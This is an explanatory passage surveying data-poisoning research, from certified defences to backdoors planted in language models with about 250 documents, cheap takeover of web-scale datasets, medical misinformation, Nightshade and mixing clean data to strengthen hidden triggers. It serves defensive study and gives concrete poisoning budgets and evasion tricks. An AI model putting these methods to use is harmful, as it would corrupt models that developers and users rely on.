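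The number v measures how much one example can affect the trained model. Training has to be random for the condition to hold. A common method limits the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to every training step. It satisfies a slightly weaker condition, which allows a small probability of failure.

If an attacker changes r examples, the defender can apply the inequality r times, so no probability grows by more than a factor of e^(rv). The same factor limits the growth of the expected test error. Suppose v is 0.1 and the expected error on clean data is 5%. Ten changes can raise it to at most 5% × e, or 13.6%. With 30 changes, the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless. A smaller v would tighten the bound, but it requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

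Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this kind of argument in 2019 to certify overall accuracy, so their result applies directly to availability attacks. The guarantee covers average accuracy over the randomness in training, and a particular trained model may do worse. Rose and Oprea describe later work that extends the approach to single predictions.

### Bounding every parameter during training

All these defences change how the model is trained. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analyse an ordinary training run. For every parameter, they keep an interval that contains all the values it could have under any permitted attack. The interval starts with zero width, because the attacker can't change the initial weights. At each training step, they calculate the lowest and highest average gradient that the attacker could cause,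 g_low and g_high, and update the ends of the interval with step size η:

θ_low ← θ_low − η g_high

θ_high ← θ_high − η g_low

If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the training method has to limit each example's gradient, since otherwise a single example could make the interval infinitely wide. If every entry of a gradient lies between −1 and 1, and the attacker can replace 100 examples in a batch of 10,000, the replacements can change each entry of the average gradient by at most 0.02. But earlier steps also leave the weights uncertain, which makes the gradients of the clean examples uncertain, so the intervals keep widening.

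After training, the defender checks whether any weights within the intervals could change a prediction. If none could, the prediction is certified. The same intervals can also be used to bound the overall error or the success of a backdoor. In the experiments, the whole analysis typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

The bounds, however, quickly become loose because Sosnin and colleagues assume the worst poison for each parameter separately, although no real attack could be the worst for all of them at once. Deep networks, long training runs and tasks with many classes loosen the bounds further, so the method often needs larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. The attacker's limit also applies to each batch rather than to the whole dataset.

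The strongest examples involve fine-tuning a few layers. Sosnin and colleagues took a network that classified eye scans as normal or abnormal and trained only its last layers on a new disease. It took about 600 wrong labels in each batch of 6,000 to reduce the certified accuracy to that of the original network. However, on MNIST with label flips, they found no setting in which their certificates beat Levine and Feizi's vote, which used 3,000 networks. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tightens the intervals with mixed-integer programming.

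### Larger certificates against label flips

Voting does much better when the defender can trust the images and only the labels are in doubt. In a second version of their method, Levine and Feizi let every network learn from all the images but only from the labels in its own group. They first train a shared feature extractor without labels, so each group's labels are needed only to train a classifier on those features. They assign images to groups without looking at the labels, so flipping a label affects only one group. With 1,000 groups on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.0% accurate and half of the test images were certified against 392 label flips. But because this version assumes the images can be trusted, it offers no guarantee against clean-label poisoning.

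Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, drop the assumption that one label flip always changes a network's vote. They calculate how many flips it takes to change each network's vote, then find the fewest flips that would change the majority. Suppose ten networks vote 7 to 3, ties go to the original winner, and changing any vote takes 20 flips. The attacker has to change three votes, which takes 60 flips, so the prediction is certified against 59 flips, compared with only two if votes alone were counted.

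Calculating the number of flips is feasible for extremely wide networks, because training one is equivalent to training a simpler model that compares inputs through a similarity function Q. With a strong enough penalty on large weights, an SVM of this kind gives every training example the same α, whatever its label. For two classes, its prediction for a test input t is then

sign of Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, xᵢ)

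Each training label in effect counts as a vote, weighted by its example's similarity to t. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the winning side. If the contributions are 5, 4, 3, 2 and −1, the total is 13. Flipping the first label reduces the total to 3, and also flipping the second reduces it to −5, so two flips change the prediction.

On CIFAR-10, a single model trained without groups kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. Levine and Feizi's certificates end at 500 because they used at most 1,000 groups. In another test, Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified half of the correctly classified images against 219 flips with ten groups, and against 173 with 1,000 groups of the same type of model. Both figures are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which came from a different classifier. For attacks that insert examples, Mohgaonkar and colleagues still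 regard partition voting as the state of the art.

The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, although the error shrinks as the width grows. The network in the CIFAR-10 experiments has one hidden layer and no nonlinear step, so it computes a linear function of features from a separate, pretrained network. The 2% result is therefore stronger evidence about linear classifiers on trusted features than about deep networks trained from scratch.

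## Poisoning language models and image generators

Developers train language models and image generators on billions of documents and pictures from the web, far more than anyone could check by hand. Voting certificates cover too few changed examples to help much at this scale. The risk therefore depends on how much of the data an outsider can tamper with and how much poisoned data it takes to change a very large model.

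### How much web data an outsider can reach

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten widely used image datasets. The publishers of these datasets distribute a list of web addresses with a caption or name for each, and users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy one and put up different pictures. At 2023 prices, an outsider could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, that is roughly 40,000 pictures.

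The outsider can't change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images is enough. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the data) in their own copy of LAION-400M, then trained a model on it to match images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers train on periodic copies of the site. If a copy is made before volunteers remove a false edit, the edit stays in that copy, even if it is gone from the site within hours. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an outsider could have altered 6.5% of the English articles in one copy. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They consider the English estimate conservative, but it doesn't account for the bans and editing limits that would probably stop someone from making so many false edits.

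Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash of each picture, a code that changes whenever the file changes, and the most popular download tool can check it. Checking the hashes stops anyone from swapping pictures, but it also rejects harmless changes such as resizing. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. Three newer datasets came out without hashes. Carlini and colleagues suggested delaying the release of each copy of Wikipedia until editors have had time to remove vandalism. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs of the attack and found none.

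Most of the text in a language model's training data comes from general web crawls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in such data, based on comments inserted into saved copies of pages. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those pages passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these gives 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training data would have to try about 190,000 pages. The estimate assumes that an attacker can post on every page with comments, which overstates the success rate where moderators review comments first.

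Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions, so poison that reads like ordinary text is evidently harder to remove.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a given amount of computation.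 They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a rare phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They had each model generate text for 300 prompts with and without the phrase, and counted the attack as successful if the phrase raised the perplexity by more than 50.

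The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well across model sizes, even though the share of poisoned data fell by a factor of more than 20.

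"Near-constant" is a fair description of the threshold, though the experiment only places it between 100 and 250 documents for each model. It could more than double from the smallest model to the largest without showing up in the results, but that is still far less than the twentyfold increase that a fixed share of the training data would require.

Souly and colleagues tested other conditions on Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training partway through and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whether poison made up 0.1% or 5% of the new data. The amount of earlier training on clean text, 35,000 or 142,000 batches, made no difference. The attack did need more examples when they were concentrated in fewer batches, perhaps because the model needs enough separate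 training steps on the poison. When batches contained only poison, the attack took about four of them, each with 1,024 examples. So 250 isn't always enough, and more complicated behaviour may need more.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. However, the researchers varied only the number of harmless instructions independently of the poison. The number of harmful requests without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, always equalled the number of poisoned examples. The experiment therefore shows only that unrelated data don't dilute the poison.

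It is less clear whether such backdoors survive in a finished product. Further training on clean text weakened them slowly, and backdoors planted during pretraining did not survive the instruction training that Souly and colleagues tried. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports more mixed results for models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the poison stated the unwanted behaviour instead of demonstrating it, the average success rate in the largest model rose from 1.1% after pretraining to 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 12.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. When the poison demonstrated the behaviour, the smallest model's rate fell from 0.2% to zero. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is much simpler than behaviour such as leaking data, and that Souly and colleagues'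 largest model was far smaller than the leading ones.

### Why a rare trigger depends on the count

A simplified model shows how the amount of clean data can drop out. Suppose a network has a weight w that affects its output only when the trigger is present. At each training step, the change in w is the step size η times the average gradient over a batch of B examples. A clean example doesn't contain the trigger, so its gradient for w is zero. If each poisoned example has a pull of q, then after k of them

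change in w ≈ kηq/B

This formula does not depend on the size of the clean dataset. In terms of influence functions, the clean data add no curvature to the loss in this direction. Real networks have no weight reserved for the trigger, so clean training disturbs the backdoor somewhat, as Souly and colleagues observed. They also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

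None of this applies to an availability attack, which has to change predictions on ordinary text. Every clean document that resembles that text counteracts the poison. Souly and colleagues' attack wasn't meant to lower general accuracy, and on eight standard tests, the poisoned Pythia model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly. They corrupted a known share of the training text and compared each model's perplexity on clean text with that of a matching clean model. The relative increase Δ approximately followed a power law in the poison fraction:

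Δ ≈ C εᵃ

If the loss is smooth and the clean model is at its minimum, a small amount of poison has no first-order effect on the average loss, so the exponent a should be 2. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues suggest that some directions in a language model's loss are so flat that training stops before the model has converged along them. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

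A fixed number of poisoned documents should do less general damage in a larger dataset, whatever the exact value of the exponent a. Going from 12 to 260 billion tokens divides ε by about 22. With the same C, the damage would fall by the same factor if a is 1, and by a factor of about 470 if a is 2. Larger models had a higher C in these experiments, which would offset some of the reduction, and a deliberate attack might do more harm than the random poison tested. Still, the predicted decrease is consistent with the results for image classifiers, where two availability attacks weakened as the training set grew, even at a constant ε.

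### False medical claims and planted preferences

Some attacks need no trigger because they target a single subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a public text collection, with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this increased harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts chosen to provoke them, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as in the 250 documents above.

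The small budget is easier to understand if we compare it only with the text about the targeted subject. The supplement to Alber and colleagues' paper shows that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common medical concepts in The Pile, while the names of particular drugs are among the rarest. The dataset contains few true claims about an obscure drug, so false claims that make up a tiny share of the whole dataset can be a large share of the text about that drug. The newsletter attack on the spam filter worked the same way.

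Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that compares a model's medical claims with a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other concepts. It caught about 92% of the harmful passages, and roughly four fifths of the passages it flagged were harmful. The defence works after training, so it doesn't require finding the poisoned data, but it can check only facts that the database covers. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, medical systems that retrieve documents or take actions often face a more pressing risk from malicious instructions hidden in those documents than from poisoned training data.

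Graf and colleagues tested whether pretraining could give a model a preference between rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data in which 0.001% to 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company. The models became more likely to complete new sentences in that company's favour, and the effect was fairly stable across model sizes. But larger models were trained on more data, so at the same percentage the largest model saw 20 times as much poison as the smallest. The results therefore don't show that a fixed amount of poison would work at every model size.

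Instruction tuning with clean data weakened the preference, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Developers instruction-tune nearly all models before release, so the bias before tuning overstates what users would see.

### Nightshade

An image generator learns from captioned pictures, and an attacker can target a single word in the captions. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) developed such an attack for artists who want to discourage companies from scraping their work. They found that in LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns each appear with fewer than 0.04% of the images, which they call concept sparsity. To corrupt what a model draws for "dog", the attacker therefore has to outweigh only the clean pictures of dogs and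 related things.

The simplest attack by Shan and colleagues pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. It succeeded with 500 to 1,000 such pairs, but anyone who compares the pictures with their captions can see the mismatch. Nightshade keeps the correct caption and slightly changes the picture, so that it still looks like a dog to a person but has the features of a cat to the model. This resembles feature collision. The differences among natural pictures partly cancel out during training, so Shan and colleagues also make the poisoned examples more alike, which lets their effects add up.

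Fewer than 100 poisoned images were enough to control what Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading open model, drew for a given word. In one case, 50 images made the model draw a cow whenever the prompt mentioned a car. Success was measured with an automatic image classifier and by asking people. The damage also spread to related words. For example, poison aimed at "fantasy art" also changed pictures of dragons.

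Concept sparsity can't fully explain why so few poisoned pictures are enough. In a collection of 600 million pictures, 0.04% is 240,000, and even "alien", the rarest of ten common prompt words that Shan and colleagues list, appears with about 52,000. A hundred poisoned pictures are far fewer than that, so the careful design of the poison must account for much of the effect. Shan and colleagues also consider developers who update an existing model with new pictures, in which case the poison may compete with far fewer new clean examples.

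Nightshade can become an availability attack if enough people use it. After 250 attacks on different words, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful images for any prompt. To cause such general damage, the attacker has to poison many concepts, and each one adds to the number of poisoned pictures needed. These results come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and newer generators may respond differently.

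### What "clean label" means for text

Nightshade fits the usual definition of clean-label poisoning because a careful person would agree that the captions match the images. Pretraining text has no separate labels, since the model learns to predict the next token. The closest equivalent to a clean-label example is a document that a careful reader would accept as genuine and correct. A doctor would reject medical misinformation by this standard, and any reader would reject gibberish. In fine-tuning, where each example is a prompt with a response, the response serves as the label, and poison is clean-label if the response properly answers the prompt.

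Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their set-up. A "teacher" model is instructed to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then continues lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on these lists, which never mention cats, sometimes becomes enthusiastic about cats too. Every list is a correct response, so a person checking the examples would have no reason to remove any.

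This works only if teacher and student start from the same base model. An attacker could meet that condition when the victim fine-tunes a public model, but probably not when a company trains its own from scratch. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If this is right, the effect might disappear when the victim trains the whole network.

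Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can make such poison stronger. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a particular first name. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written without the instruction for prompts with other names or none, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. With twenty times as much poison and no clean data, the student answered in German at most 4% of the time.

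Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't determine what the model associates with German. Suppose the model's tendency to use German is a + b, where a comes from the number task and b from the name. Every poisoned example contains both, so any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data, and a penalty on large weights would make each 0.5. Clean lists contain the task without the name and have no German, so adding them pushes a to 0 and b to 1. Only b matters on an unrelated question that contains the name, so the tendency to use German there doubles. Clarke and colleagues argue that a real model at first gives most of the weight to the task, which would make the increase even larger.

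The students in the German experiment also used LoRA, so the result doesn't answer the objection to subliminal learning. But the strengthening effect doesn't depend on LoRA or subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues trained all the weights of a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the wrong label "7". The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The classifier mistook 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 for a 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

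The attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one experiment, adding clean data to 600 poisoned examples, which gave outdated names in answer to questions about birds, led Gemma-3-4b-it, a small open model, to adopt a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its responses to prompts with the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, it did so in 7.7%. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing it with clean data of the same kind.
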